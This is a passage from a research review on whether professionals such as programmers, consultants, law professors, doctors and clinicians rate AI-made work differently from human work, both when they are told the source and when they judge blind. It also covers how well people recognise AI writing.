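This experiment measured attention rather than ratings, and some of the extra time may have gone into comparing the code with the prompt. But the interviews suggest why reviewers might rate the same code differently. One game developer said that strangely complex code probably has a reason behind it if a human wrote it, but immediately looks suspicious if an AI did. A test manager trusted AI more than humans to get the logic right but expected lower-quality code in other respects. If reviewers' expectations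 vary this much, an average effect near zero could hide lower ratings from some reviewers and higher ratings from others.

Reviewers of code labeled as machine-written have to decide how much they trust the machine. If a colleague instead discloses using AI, they can assume that a competent person checked the result, but they may also wonder how much of it the colleague understands.

It isn't obvious whether people will mark down work more when it is labeled as AI-assisted or as made by AI alone. Butler and colleagues suggest that their disclosure may have been harmless because a named human was still accountable for the code. But they also cite thirteen experiments in which Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that people trust someone who discloses AI use less than someone who doesn't. Schilke and Reimann also argue that people trust the discloser less than an AI working alone, because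 it is unclear who is responsible for shared work.

Programmers increasingly have to judge AI-written code, because AI agents now write entire pull requests. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, examined public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. In mid-2025, more than half of the accepted pull requests written by agents had received no human review. By early 2026, this share had fallen towards the rate for human-written pull requests, about 14%.

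Reviewers seem to have become less willing to accept agents' work unchecked, but this is not evidence of prejudice, because the agents' changes may have differed from the human ones in quality, size or risk. Agarwal and colleagues also found that agents' work received either more or less independent review than human work, depending on whether they counted the developer who had started the agent as an independent reviewer.

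### Consultants and the research briefs

In June 2023, Yang, Allen and colleagues tested whether disclosing AI use changed how managers at a large consulting firm rated work (*GPT in the Loop*). They hired two master's students with consulting experience to act as junior analysts and write four research briefs for fictitious clients. The analysts first wrote each brief without AI, then used ChatGPT to produce a second version. Each manager rated both versions of two briefs. The researchers told the managers in one classroom which versions were made with ChatGPT, but did not tell those in another.

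The managers who were not told could not distinguish the versions. They thought the analysts had used ChatGPT in 77% of cases, whether or not the analysts had. But they expected the firm's partners to be 9 percentage points more likely to accept the ChatGPT version. However, that version also benefited from an extra round of work, because the analysts had written a complete brief before they turned to ChatGPT.

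Disclosure raised ratings. Managers who knew the source would have included about 13 percentage points more of a brief's content in a client pitch. They also found the briefs somewhat more engaging, although that difference did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. Yang and colleagues conclude in their abstract that disclosing the use of GPT improved evaluations, but disclosure helped the briefs written without ChatGPT just as much.

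The experiment doesn't show that managers prefer work with an AI label. Managers who weren't told whether AI was used suspected it in most of the briefs, so disclosure may have removed an unpleasant doubt. Managers may also have appreciated the analysts' openness. The two rooms could have differed in some other way, such as a remark by whoever was running the session. Managers also didn't fully believe the disclosure. When told that a brief involved no ChatGPT, they still thought it did 41% of the time.

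The sample was also very small. Of the 45 managers who came, 27 completed both parts of the training session that included the experiment. Of those 27, 16 knew the source and 11 did not. Yang and colleagues call the results preliminary. All the managers had volunteered for training in using generative AI, so they were probably more favourable to it than their colleagues.

The managers strongly wanted junior analysts to disclose their use of ChatGPT, rating this 4.3 out of 5 on average. They were about 0.7 points less willing to disclose their own use to their supervisors. Even people who don't mark down AI-assisted work may worry that their boss will.

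### Does familiarity remove the penalty?

Butler and colleagues argue that the penalty disappears once AI use is normal. Among their participants, 97.8% used AI to write code at least occasionally, and 55% did so often or always. The result matches what Gai, Hou and Tu found among adopters:

| Reviewers | Effect of disclosed AI use on perceived competence | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
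| Chinese company, non-adopters | −0.46 | −0.61 to −0.31 |
| Chinese company, adopters | −0.02 | −0.23 to +0.19 |
| Microsoft, nearly all AI users | −0.03 | −0.13 to +0.06 |

All the effects are roughly in standard deviations. The first two intervals are rough calculations from the implied group sizes, and the third comes from Butler and colleagues.

Familiarity with AI could reduce the penalty in two ways. Engineers who use AI may learn that getting good code from it takes skill, and stop treating its use as a sign of weakness. Or the norm may matter, because using AI can't mark anyone out as a weak programmer if nearly everyone does it. The Chinese results support the first explanation, because adopters and non-adopters worked at the same company under the same norms. The Microsoft experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

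But adopters may have been more tolerant before they started using AI. Men and younger engineers at the Chinese company were more likely to adopt the assistant, and Gai told HR Reporter that the penalty came most often from senior men who had not adopted it. Age, rank or general attitudes to new technology could explain both who adopted AI and who penalised its use. Engineers who already regarded AI use as a sign of incompetence may also have avoided it for that reason.

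In a separate survey by the same researchers, 919 engineers rated how strongly they agreed that their manager would think less of their coding ability for using AI. Adoption was 61% among those who expected almost no penalty and 33% among those who expected a substantial one. The survey measured what engineers thought their managers believed, not their own opinions. Expecting a penalty was linked to lower adoption, but comparing adopters with non-adopters can't show which came first.

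Another possibility is that many Microsoft reviewers never noticed the disclosure. Butler and colleagues did not ask them, but searched the optional written feedback for references to AI. They found them in 28 of 238 responses (12%) about work with disclosed AI use and 7 of 236 about the rest. Some reviewers clearly noticed the disclosure, and more than 12% may have, since people can notice a label without commenting on it.

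A simple calculation shows how much this matters. If people who miss a label don't react to it, then:

Measured effect = effect on those who notice × share who notice

The overall penalty at the Chinese company would be about −0.28 on Butler and colleagues' scale, and the lower end of their confidence interval is −0.130. Their experiment therefore rules out a penalty of −0.28 among reviewers who noticed the label only if those reviewers did at least 0.130 / 0.28, or about 46%, of the reviews. That share is quite plausible for a one-sentence label in a very short message, but nobody measured it. Khojah and colleagues' highlighted notice did change professionals' behaviour, though it credited the code to a machine and also displayed a prompt.

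The two companies also differ in many ways besides familiarity with AI. Microsoft sells AI coding tools, and its engineers had to email their results to the study's coordinator, so some may have hesitated to criticise a colleague for using AI. The Microsoft experiment took place in late 2025, when AI tools were much better than those the Chinese company had in 2024, and people have less reason to doubt someone who relies on a better tool. It also left the invented authors' gender ambiguous, and the Chinese penalty was larger for women. Gender probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because even the smaller penalty for men would be about −0.19 on the Microsoft scale, outside the confidence interval.

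Evidence from other groups fits the familiarity explanation less well. Only 4 of the 27 consulting managers had used ChatGPT at work, yet disclosing its use did not lower the ratings they gave. However, these managers had chosen to attend AI training. Schilke and Reimann found that people with a favourable view of technology lost less trust but still lost some, though a favourable view of technology is not the same as daily experience with AI.

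Familiarity with AI remains a plausible cause, and any penalty among engineers who use AI is probably small. A stronger test would be to give randomly chosen engineers early access to an AI assistant, then months later ask all the engineers to review identical code. The code would carry a prominent notice that AI was used, and reviewers would be asked whether they saw it. If the engineers with early access penalised AI use less, their greater experience with it would be the likely reason, because access was assigned at random.

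## How do lawyers and doctors rate AI work when they do not know its source?

Lawyers' and doctors' blind ratings of AI work vary by task. When law professors compared short answers to students' questions without knowing who had written them, they chose the AI's answer over a colleague's about three times out of four. Specialist doctors have rated an AI system's consultations above those of primary care doctors, but radiologists preferred their colleagues' summaries of scans to those of a general-purpose AI model. Blind ratings show whether specialists still prefer human work when they don't know which work is human, but not whether knowing the source would change their ratings.

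### Sixteen law professors and forty questions

*Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders et al., 2026) describes an experiment with 16 professors from 14 US law schools who all taught contract law from the same casebook. Each professor submitted eight questions of the kind that first-year students ask after class, and the researchers selected 40. Ten were about a particular case or statute, ten about a legal doctrine, ten about an invented situation and ten about the policy behind a rule. In one invented situation, somebody promises $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race, then shouts "I REVOKE!" through a bullhorn when the swimmers are halfway.

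Each professor answered ten questions that someone else had submitted. Two Google systems answered all 40 questions: Gemini 2.5 Pro, and NotebookLM, which also had access to the casebook. The professors then compared anonymous answers side by side, two at a time, and chose the one they would rather give a student. They could not declare a tie, and they never judged their own answers. They made 2,918 comparisons, some between the two AI systems.

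Judges preferred the AI answer in 75.33% of comparisons with professors' answers. All 16 judges chose AI more often than not, and the lowest rate for any judge was 56%. Judges could also flag any answer as harmful to learning, and on average they flagged 3.53% of AI answers and 12.06% of professors' answers. The AI's advantage was about as large on invented situations, which require applying the law to new facts, as on questions that mostly test memory.

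### How alike were the answers?

Length or formatting might have influenced the judges, so the researchers told both AI systems to avoid bullet points and filler and to write 50 to 108 words, ideally about 90, going up to 155 only if the question needed it. They also lightly standardised the formatting of every answer before the judging. They left in phrases such as "great question" because many of the professors had used them too.

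The answers were only approximately matched in length, because the word limits came from sample answers that the professors had submitted with their own questions, not from the answers that the judges later compared. In a statistical model of the judges' choices, an answer one standard deviation longer than the other had nearly twice the odds of being chosen.

Salinas and colleagues also measured features such as reading ease, confident wording and references to legal sources. The AI answers won more often than these features together would predict, so the judges were probably responding to substance as well. But the measures were crude. Reading ease, for example, depends only on word and sentence length, so it doesn't measure how well an explanation is organised.

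### Did the judges agree with each other?

A preference for AI would mean less if each judge had a different idea of a good answer. Salinas and colleagues argue that the judges applied a shared professional standard, because they agreed more often than a minimum calculated from the AI's win rate. This is weak evidence, because by the paper's own formulas agreement can never fall below that minimum.

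Chance is a better benchmark. Gemini won about 76% of its contests with professors. Two judges who each picked it at random 76% of the time would sometimes both pick it and sometimes both reject it:

Chance agreement = 0.76² + 0.24² ≈ 0.64

The judges' actual agreement averaged about 0.77 on policy questions, 0.68 on cases and statutes, and 0.65 on doctrine and invented situations. Only their agreement on policy questions was well above chance, which is surprising because those questions rarely have one right answer.

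The results for individual professors are better evidence of a common standard. One professor's answers beat the AI 3% of the time and another's 51%. Judges with purely private tastes would be unlikely to produce such a wide range. Judges were also less likely to choose AI over a professor whose answers the other judges had liked.

### The best professor and the average professor

The AI's 75% win rate against the 16 professors combined shows that it beat the typical answer in the group, but the weakest professors' answers raised that figure. The most successful professor roughly tied with the AI, placing between Gemini and NotebookLM when Salinas and colleagues ranked the professors and AI tools on a single scale of strength.

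In this experiment, AI was therefore better than the average professor and about as good as the best one. The comparison with the average matters to a student who would otherwise ask whichever professor is available, while the comparison with the best matters to anyone who wants to know whether AI can do something that no professor in the group could. This experiment provides little evidence that it can. The averages for harmful answers need the same care, because the professors' individual rates ranged from 1% to almost 40%, and at least one professor had a lower rate than either AI system.

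About ten short answers each are also too few to reliably identify the best of 16 professors, because the top scorer has usually been a little lucky. The AI may therefore be slightly better than the professor who is actually best. However, none of the professors were trying to write the best possible answer.

### What the judges may have been rewarding

The instructions asked the professors to spend no more than three minutes on each answer and to avoid research. An early email suggested that they imagine a long line of students and an important faculty meeting. These conditions resemble office hours, but they limit the professors much more than the AI, because a language model can write 90 words in seconds. The professors still had a reason to try, since the researchers had told them that their answers would compete with AI. Unfamiliar questions do not explain the result either, because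 the professors marked only 14 of their 153 answers as outside their course or as requiring research, and excluding those answers left the result almost unchanged.

Nobody independently checked the answers for legal errors, so the experiment measures which answers experts prefer rather than which are correct. The researchers asked judges to consider accuracy along with clarity and usefulness, but in testing a choice took about 45 seconds. A judge working at that speed could miss a confidently stated mistake, as many physicians in Gaube and colleagues' study did when given wrong X-ray advice. The professors who wrote the questions said more than half had a clear answer, so the researchers could have checked the responses to those.

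*The Uncomfortable Lesson of "Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers"*, a commentary on the paper, argues that some of the best teaching happens when a professor rejects the usual way of framing an issue. A panel of judges will tend to favour the conventional explanation, which language models are good at producing. This could make an original teacher look worse than a merely competent one, although a confused first-year student may need the conventional explanation.

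The professors were also self-selected. The researchers invited all 60 who had recently taught from the casebook, and 16 took part, with professors from the highest-ranked schools over-represented. The paper has exactly 16 authors from outside Stanford, at 14 law schools, so the judges were probably co-authors. People who volunteer for a study of AI tutoring may be more open to AI than their colleagues, but openness alone probably would not help them pick out its answers when the source was hidden.

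All the questions were about contract law, a standard first-year subject with a very large published literature. AI may do worse in specialised or fast-changing areas of law. Julian Nyarko, who led the research, said in Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* that the team was not advocating wholesale adoption of AI tutors, and that it was still an open question how to use them to improve learning.

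### Does this show that the professors were unbiased?

These professors did not favour their peers when they judged blind. This is evidence, at least for this task, against the idea that specialists prefer human work because they can see faults in the AI's. If the AI answers had contained serious faults that were obvious to a contracts professor, they should not have won three-quarters of the time.

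The result is much weaker evidence about prejudice. If disclosing each answer's source had cut the AI's win rate from 75% to 60%, the professors would have been biased against AI while still preferring its answers. Disclosure might also have made no difference. Salinas and colleagues did not test it, so their data fit both possibilities. They also had no comparison group from outside law, which they would have needed to estimate an own-field penalty.

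A label might have changed the contracts professors' ratings. In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024), lawyers and law students rated legal documents as more correct when the label said a human wrote them. But the two studies used different people and documents, so they do not show whether the professors would have done the same.

AI did much worse in another study of office-hours questions. Four patent law professors graded three AI tools' answers to 185 questions about a patent casebook, knowing the answers came from AI. According to TaxProf Blog's *Can AI Hold Office Hours?*, they judged 26% of GPT-4o's answers, 14% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and 31% of NotebookLM's to be harmful to learning. The contracts professors flagged fewer than 4% of NotebookLM's answers.

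Disclosure may not explain the difference, because the patent professors also tested older models in a different subject and graded each answer on its own instead of choosing between two. Two of them had written the casebook, so they may have been unusually quick to notice a departure from it. They concluded that AI was not ready to hold office hours, but they reported no grades for human answers, so their results can't show how far AI fell short of the people who hold them now. If contracts professors find 12% of one another's answers harmful, a rate of 14% for Claude may not be much worse than the rate for a professor given three minutes to answer.

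### Exams and legal practice

*Investigating LLM's Problem Solving Capability* (2026) describes an experiment at the University of Minnesota Law School, run before the current AI systems existed, in which ChatGPT's law exams were graded blind. ChatGPT averaged about a C+, below the student mean. Its essays were coherent and stated many rules accurately, but they often missed key issues or applied the law in too little depth.

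More recent models have done better, though not all of them. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), researchers slipped essays by eight AI models in with those of 42 people taking a Thai bar exam. The AI essays averaged 13.12 out of 30, and the human essays averaged 12.04. The two best models each scored 20, one point below the top human, but five of the eight scored at or below the human median of 11.5.

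The models did worst on a question about partnerships. To earn most of the marks, a candidate had to distinguish the rules that govern partners' dealings with each other from those that govern their liability to outsiders, and then apply the second set. Good prose can't make up for missing that step when the examiner is looking for it, but someone choosing between two short explanations might not notice the omission.

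The human competition was also weaker in Thailand. Roughly matching exam candidates is less impressive than beating law professors, even professors limited to three minutes. The two studies differ in the length of the work, the grading method and the skill of the humans, and any of these could explain why AI won easily in one and only kept pace in the other.

Practising lawyers have less often rated client work blind, although GDPval, an OpenAI evaluation in which professionals compare AI and human work, includes some legal tasks. A contract or court filing has to fit the client's circumstances and hold up when an opponent looks for weaknesses. Office-hours answers and exam essays don't test this, so AI's success at them is a poor guide to how practising lawyers would rate its work on a real case.

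### Doctors answering strangers' questions

An early medical comparison had a result very similar to the law professors'. In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) took 195 questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified physicians volunteer answers. They collected ChatGPT's answers in December 2022, when it ran on GPT-3.5. Three health professionals compared each pair of answers without knowing the source, and they preferred the chatbot's in 78.6% of the 585 evaluations. On a five-point scale, they rated the quality of the chatbot's answers 4.13 on average and the physicians' 3.26.

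In this study, the researchers did not match the answers for length, and the chatbot's averaged 211 words to the physicians' 52. The raters' preference for the chatbot fell to 71.4% when the physician's reply was longer than the median, and to 62.0% when it was among the longest quarter. The decline suggests that much of the chatbot's advantage came from length, or from the extra care that a longer reply usually reflects. The raters were also co-authors of the paper and did not assess accuracy separately. An unpaid doctor's quick reply to a stranger is a low standard for judging medical advice, and Ayers and colleagues acknowledge that such exchanges may not resemble a doctor's messages to patients.

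In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 50 questions from the same forum. Four doctors rated 100 AI answers, along with one physician's reply to each question. The study was designed to test a rating form, and the researchers warn against treating the replies as a benchmark of what physicians can do. They hid which AI model had written each answer but kept its formatting and links, so the doctors could probably tell the AI answers from the forum replies.

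Longer answers do not always get higher ratings. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a study of advice about drug treatment, physicians outperformed ChatGPT even though their answers had a median of 77 words and ChatGPT's had a median of 186. The evaluators were meant to be blind to the source, but they recognised almost every AI answer, so their lower ratings of those answers could reflect either worse advice or a dislike of AI.

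### Specialists and Google's AMIE

Google tested AMIE, an AI system that interviews patients and proposes diagnoses, on a more demanding task. In *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), actors playing patients had text conversations with AMIE and with primary care doctors. Specialists rated the conversations and the resulting diagnoses and treatment plans, again without knowing the source. They rated AMIE significantly higher than the doctors on 28 of 32 measures.

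The four exceptions all concerned diagnosis and treatment. The specialists saw no significant difference between AMIE and the doctors in making appropriate referrals, arranging suitable follow-up, avoiding inappropriate treatment or avoiding making things up. These are some of the measures that matter most for safety, so AMIE's lead on the others does not show that it was safer. The doctors were also at a disadvantage because they rarely diagnose patients by typing.

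Later studies tested AMIE with images and video. In *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), patients could share material such as medical images, and 18 specialists in dermatology, cardiology and internal medicine again gave AMIE higher average ratings than primary care doctors. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) used video, so typing was no longer a handicap. Clinical evaluators rated AMIE as equal to or better than the doctors in all six areas they assessed. An AI is harder to disguise on video than in text, but the researchers knew the correct diagnosis for each case, so they could check performance independently of the ratings. AMIE's first choice was right in 91% of cases and the doctors' in 77%. The gap narrowed when the researchers counted each side's top three diagnoses.

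These ratings are evidence that specialists are not generally reluctant to give AI credit. They do not show how specialists would compare AI with their own peers, because the human consultations came from primary care doctors. A cardiologist who rates AMIE above a family doctor on a heart problem may still rate it below other cardiologists.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) also tested AMIE with real patients. Clinicians rated its conversations favourably in nearly all of the 98 cases, and tended to rate them more highly than the patients did. The conversation ratings covered only AMIE, so they can't show whether a doctor would have done better.

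### Where radiologists preferred human work

A study of radiology reports found the opposite. Zanardo, Albano and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI write reports like a radiologist?*, mixed 21 reports by GPT-4o with 104 by radiologists, all on MRI scans of the lower spine. A radiologist, two radiology residents, a general practitioner and an orthopaedic surgeon rated them without being told who or what had written each one. All five gave the radiologists' reports higher scores. For example, one resident's median score for the description of the findings was 5 out of 5 for the human reports and 2 for the AI ones.

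The comparison was uneven because the radiologists had written about real patients after looking at their scans, while GPT-4o wrote from clinical scenarios that the researchers had prepared, without any scans. The raters did not see the scans either, so they could judge only whether a report was clear, detailed and consistent. The researchers found no false statements in the AI reports, which suggests that the raters objected to thin or poorly structured writing rather than to errors.

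Phadke, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions*, studied the impression, the short summary at the end of a radiology report that tells the patient's doctor what matters. For 200 CT scans of cancer patients, they compared the original radiologist's impression with two AI versions based on the same findings. One came from GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model, and the other from a custom model trained on two to five years of reports by the same radiologists. The raters chose a favourite for each scan without knowing the sources.

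The table gives the percentage of cases in which raters chose the human impression minus the percentage in which they chose the AI impression. A positive number means they preferred the human impression.

| Raters | Human minus GPT-4.1 | Human minus custom model |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists who wrote the originals | +48.5 | +9.0 |
| Other radiologists | +28.7 | −1.3 |
| Oncologists | −3.3 | −5.4 |

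Only the two large differences in the GPT-4.1 column are statistically significant. The radiologists who wrote the originals may have recognised their own style, even after at least six months, but that can't explain why other radiologists also preferred the human versions to GPT-4.1's.

Both groups of radiologists rated GPT-4.1's impressions about as correct as the human ones and slightly more complete, so accuracy doesn't explain the preference for human work either. They objected to the length. GPT-4.1's impressions averaged 75 words and the radiologists' 41, and on a three-point scale for conciseness the other radiologists rated GPT-4.1's impressions 1.36 and the human ones 2.72. With the custom model, which averaged 34 words and had learned the radiologists' habits, the preference for human work almost disappeared. Extra detail seems to have helped the AI in answers to patients' questions,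 but it counted against the AI in summaries for busy doctors.

Since nobody knew the sources, the gap between radiologists and oncologists reflects a disagreement about what makes a good summary, not a bias among radiologists against AI work in their own field. The radiologists are not obviously right. They write these summaries partly for oncologists, who found GPT-4.1's slightly clearer and just as useful.

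The study had only ten raters, and some of the researchers worked for Rad AI, which makes the custom model. When several radiologists who had not written the originals rated the same case, they agreed fairly well about which impressions were concise, but only slightly more than expected by chance about which were correct or which was best. Another panel of three might therefore have chosen differently between the human and custom versions, though it would probably still have found GPT-4.1's impressions too long.

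Other radiology studies have found smaller differences. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review, describes a large study of chest X-rays in which readers accepted 70.5% of AI reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports, a difference of 2.8 percentage points. Without the human figure for comparison, the rejection of nearly three in ten AI reports would look like a serious failure.

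## Does hiding the source remove the bias?

Hiding the source doesn't stop raters from guessing it, and professionals give much higher marks to work they believe a person made. This could mean that a bias against AI survives blinding, or that raters assume AI made whatever they dislike. A blind test can still compare AI and human work fairly if raters guess no better than chance, but not if they recognise AI's style.

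### Psychologists and an advice column

In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025) tested 43 licensed Swedish-speaking clinicians (40 psychologists and three psychotherapists). The clinicians read letters about mental health and relationships from the Swedish newspaper Dagens Nyheter. Each letter came with the newspaper expert's published answer and an answer from a chatbot built on GPT-4. The researchers had removed obvious signs of AI writing, such as bullet points. The clinicians rated each answer from 1 to 5, guessed who had written it and chose the one they preferred. They judged 104 pairs of answers in total.

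The clinicians' guesses about who wrote the answers were correct 45% of the time, which is consistent with chance. The table compares average ratings by actual author and by guessed author.

| Measure | Written by AI | Written by expert | Believed AI | Believed expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific quality | 3.46 | 3.21 | 2.93 | 3.75 |
| Emotional empathy (sharing feelings) | 3.45 | 3.05 | 2.42 | 4.12 |
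| Cognitive empathy (understanding feelings) | 3.67 | 3.39 | 2.91 | 4.19 |
| Motivational empathy (wanting to help) | 3.66 | 3.27 | 2.83 | 4.13 |

The AI answers scored higher on every measure, although only the differences in emotional and motivational empathy were statistically significant. The gaps between believed experts and believed AI were far larger, and all were significant. In 93.55% of cases, clinicians preferred the answer they took to be an expert's. (The abstract gives this as a percentage of participants, but no whole number out of 43 produces it, so it is presumably a percentage of comparisons.)

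The researchers wanted 64 clinicians for the ratings and more than 95 for the yes-or-no questions, but ran out of time and money before recruiting that many. The clinicians may therefore have had a slight ability to spot AI that the study was too small to detect. One columnist wrote 67% of the expert answers, so the study mostly compared the chatbot with one person. Removing the bullet points improved the blinding, but it meant the clinicians did not rate the chatbot's exact output.

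### Which comes first, the guess or the rating?

Franke Föyen and colleagues interpret the link between guesses and ratings as a bias towards experts, with clinicians marking an answer down because they suspect it came from AI. But clinicians might instead find an answer cold or shallow and then conclude that AI wrote it. The same problem applies to the requirements documents in the first section, which scored lower when raters thought AI had written them.

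An invented example shows that the second process can produce the whole pattern without biased ratings. Suppose raters read 100 AI answers, 60 good and 40 poor, and 100 human answers, 40 good and 60 poor. They give every good answer a 4 and every poor answer a 2, whoever they think wrote it. Then they guess the author from the quality alone, attributing 80% of the good answers to a person and 80% of the poor ones to AI.

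| | Good answers (rated 4) | Poor answers (rated 2) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believed human | 80 | 20 | 3.6 |
| Believed AI | 20 | 80 | 2.4 |

Answers that raters believe are human score 1.2 points higher, although the beliefs have no influence on the ratings. The raters correctly identify 44 of the 100 AI answers (12 good ones and 32 poor ones) and 44 of the 100 human answers. Their accuracy is therefore 44%, slightly below chance, because they expect the AI answers to be worse, but these average 3.2 and the human answers 2.8. These results closely resemble the clinicians'.

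Bias alone could produce the same gap. If all the answers were equally good and raters guessed the source at random, but took off 1.2 points whenever they suspected AI, the answers they believed were human would score 1.2 points higher. The correlation is consistent with either explanation, and both processes may contribute.

The 93.55% figure doesn't help either. Someone who assumes that AI wrote the worse of two answers will naturally prefer the other one.

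### A hundred clinicians and no human texts

In *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations*, Oren, Hertz-Palmor and colleagues (2026) tested whether quality affects the guess by varying the quality of invented case histories of patients with post-traumatic stress disorder. AI models wrote all of them, but some had more detailed instructions than others. The most basic instructions gave only facts about the patient, such as age, occupation and type of trauma. A second version added statements about the patient's symptoms and thoughts. The fullest version also specified how the patient's memories, beliefs and coping habits kept the disorder going.

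One hundred licensed clinicians rated the histories without knowing which model or instructions had produced them. They attributed 77.8% of the most basic histories to AI, 50.8% of the middle group and 14.7% of the fullest. They never attributed the fullest histories to AI when GPT-5.4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of the strongest models, had written them. On three-point scales for clarity, relevance and importance, they rated the fullest histories more than a point higher than the most basic ones.

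Because AI wrote every text, the clinicians could not have been detecting a real difference between human and AI authors. The researchers controlled the instructions, so the differences in the guesses must come from the texts. This is good evidence that clinicians are more likely to suspect AI when a text is weaker.

The experiment doesn't show that clinicians noticed quality itself. The fuller instructions also produced more individual detail, which a clinician might take as a sign of a human author even in a badly written history. The experiment also doesn't rule out bias in the ratings, because clinicians who suspected that AI had written a weak history may then have marked it down further.

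### Favourite pictures and poems

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, found the same link between liking and perceived authorship in art. They analysed an online test in which people judged whether a human or AI had made each of 50 pictures, then named their favourite. The 9,152 respondents in the analysis were 22.1 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their favourite, after adjusting for how human the picture looked to everyone else and how often the respondent answered "human". The link was about equally strong for AI-made and human-made favourites.

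Respondents who considered themselves experts in human art identified more pictures correctly than others did, but showed a similar link between how much they liked a picture and whether they thought AI had made it. The link was much weaker, at 7.4 points, among the 63 people who described AI art as their job or greatest passion. They may have judged by familiar signs of AI instead of by how much they liked a picture, though the group is small.

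Respondents named their favourite picture only after all their guesses, so they may have chosen from those they had already decided were made by humans. Chen and colleagues therefore reanalysed an experiment in which 230 people rated each of ten poems before guessing whether a human or an AI wrote it. Each extra point on a seven-point scale raised the chance of a "human" guess by 11.5 percentage points, even though the AI poems had higher ratings on average. The link was no weaker among participants who wrote poetry.

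Asking for the rating first doesn't show whether the rating affects the guess about who wrote the poem or the reverse, because a reader can suspect AI halfway through a poem and rate it accordingly. Chen and colleagues add two other explanations for the link. Some other impression, such as a sense that the author meant something, might raise both the rating and the chance of a "human" guess. People might also want their second answer to be consistent with their first. The researchers conclude that only a study that manipulates either how much readers like a poem or who they believe wrote it can show which affects the other.

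The poetry experiment did manipulate belief in two other groups. Participants told that named poets had written the poems rated them 0.81 points higher than participants told that AI had. Those who had to guess rated the poems they believed were human-written 0.89 points higher than the ones they believed were AI-written. Belief could therefore explain most of that second gap, but the similarity between the two gaps doesn't prove that it does. The human label also named a well-known poet, which probably had a larger effect than the word "human" alone would have.

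The two numbers are further apart among mental health professionals. In the experiment by Maslej and colleagues, the AI label lowered psychiatrists' ratings of summaries by about 0.4 points, while the gap in scientific quality ratings among Franke Föyen and colleagues' clinicians was 0.82 points, also on a five-point scale. If suspecting that AI wrote a text affects ratings no more than an explicit label does, about half of the gap needs another explanation. This estimate is rough because the studies used different kinds of text and different professionals.

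### How much bias gets through a blind test?

Even if suspicion lowers ratings, it doesn't necessarily distort a comparison between AI and human work. When raters suspect both equally often, both lose the same number of points on average and the difference between them is unaffected. The distortion depends on whether raters suspect AI work more often than human work:

Distortion = effect of suspicion on a rating × (share of AI work suspected − share of human work suspected)

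In the advice column experiment, 45% accuracy means that the clinicians suspected the experts' answers of being AI-written about 10 percentage points more often than the chatbot's. Even if suspicion caused the entire 0.82-point gap in scientific quality between answers they suspected and answers they didn't, the distortion would be −0.82 × −0.10, or about 0.08 points in AI's favour, compared with the AI answers' actual lead of 0.25 points. Blinding therefore worked reasonably well for the comparison, even if every clinician was biased. However, a wrong guess could still have raised or lowered an individual answer's score by most of a point.

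If raters always recognise AI work, the second part of the formula is 100% and the bias has its full effect, as it would if the source were disclosed. This nearly happened in the study of drug treatment advice, where evaluators recognised almost every AI answer.

### Who can recognise AI writing?

Most professionals are poor at telling AI writing from human writing. *Confidence without consensus?* (Hack, Resnik and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which eight urologists each read 60 abstracts of urology studies. Each study had its published abstract and one each by Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The urologists recognised 49.3% of the AI abstracts, but also attributed 37.6% of the human ones to AI. They recognised Claude's abstracts least often (40.0%) and GPT's most often (56.8%). Confident urologists were no more likely to be right. The eight agreed on which abstracts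 were AI-written no more than chance would predict, so they do not seem to have been picking up the same signs.

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, lists similar results in other professions. In one study, 63 university lecturers read texts written in the style of academic theses and correctly identified 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones. In another, experienced running coaches often could not tell an AI's half-marathon training plan from a human expert's.

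Clinicians who regularly review case reports did no better than chance at identifying AI-written ones in a test by Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026), described in *MedCaseAgent*. Each of the 32 clinicians saw five pairs of reports, with one published report and one AI-written report on the same patient in each pair. They had to say which one AI had written and which was better. Twenty-six clinicians identified the AI report in at most three of their five pairs, exactly the number expected if all 32 had guessed at random. The clinicians preferred the AI report more often than the published one.

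However, this test could miss a modest ability to recognise the AI report. If every clinician could recognise it 60% of the time, we would still expect about 21 of the 32 to get no more than three pairs right, and the observed 26 doesn't clearly rule that out. The result does rule out the near-perfect recognition that would make blinding pointless.

Some people can recognize AI writing without being told the source. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired nine freelancers to read articles in the style of newspapers and magazines and judge whether a person or AI had written them. Four of the freelancers rarely or never used AI for writing, and they were confident in their answers even though these were close to random. The other five often used it for tasks such as editing and copywriting. In the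 first 60 articles, these five identified 92.7% of the AI articles and mistook 3.3% of the human ones for AI. Over 300 articles, their majority vote was wrong once.

The experienced readers had no training for the test and received no feedback. They looked for words that AI overuses, such as "crucial" and "testament", as well as formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings. The inexperienced readers tended to suspect any unusual word or neutral tone. Paraphrasing the AI articles did little to fool the experienced group.

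The table shows what share of a bias would remain in a blind test with each kind of rater, if raters' suspicions about the source affected their ratings as strongly as a label would.

| Raters and texts | AI texts suspected | Human texts suspected | Share of bias that gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urologists, abstracts | 49.3% | 37.6% | 12% |
| Lecturers, academic texts | 57% | 36% | 21% |
| Infrequent AI writers, articles | 56.7% | 52.5% | 4% |
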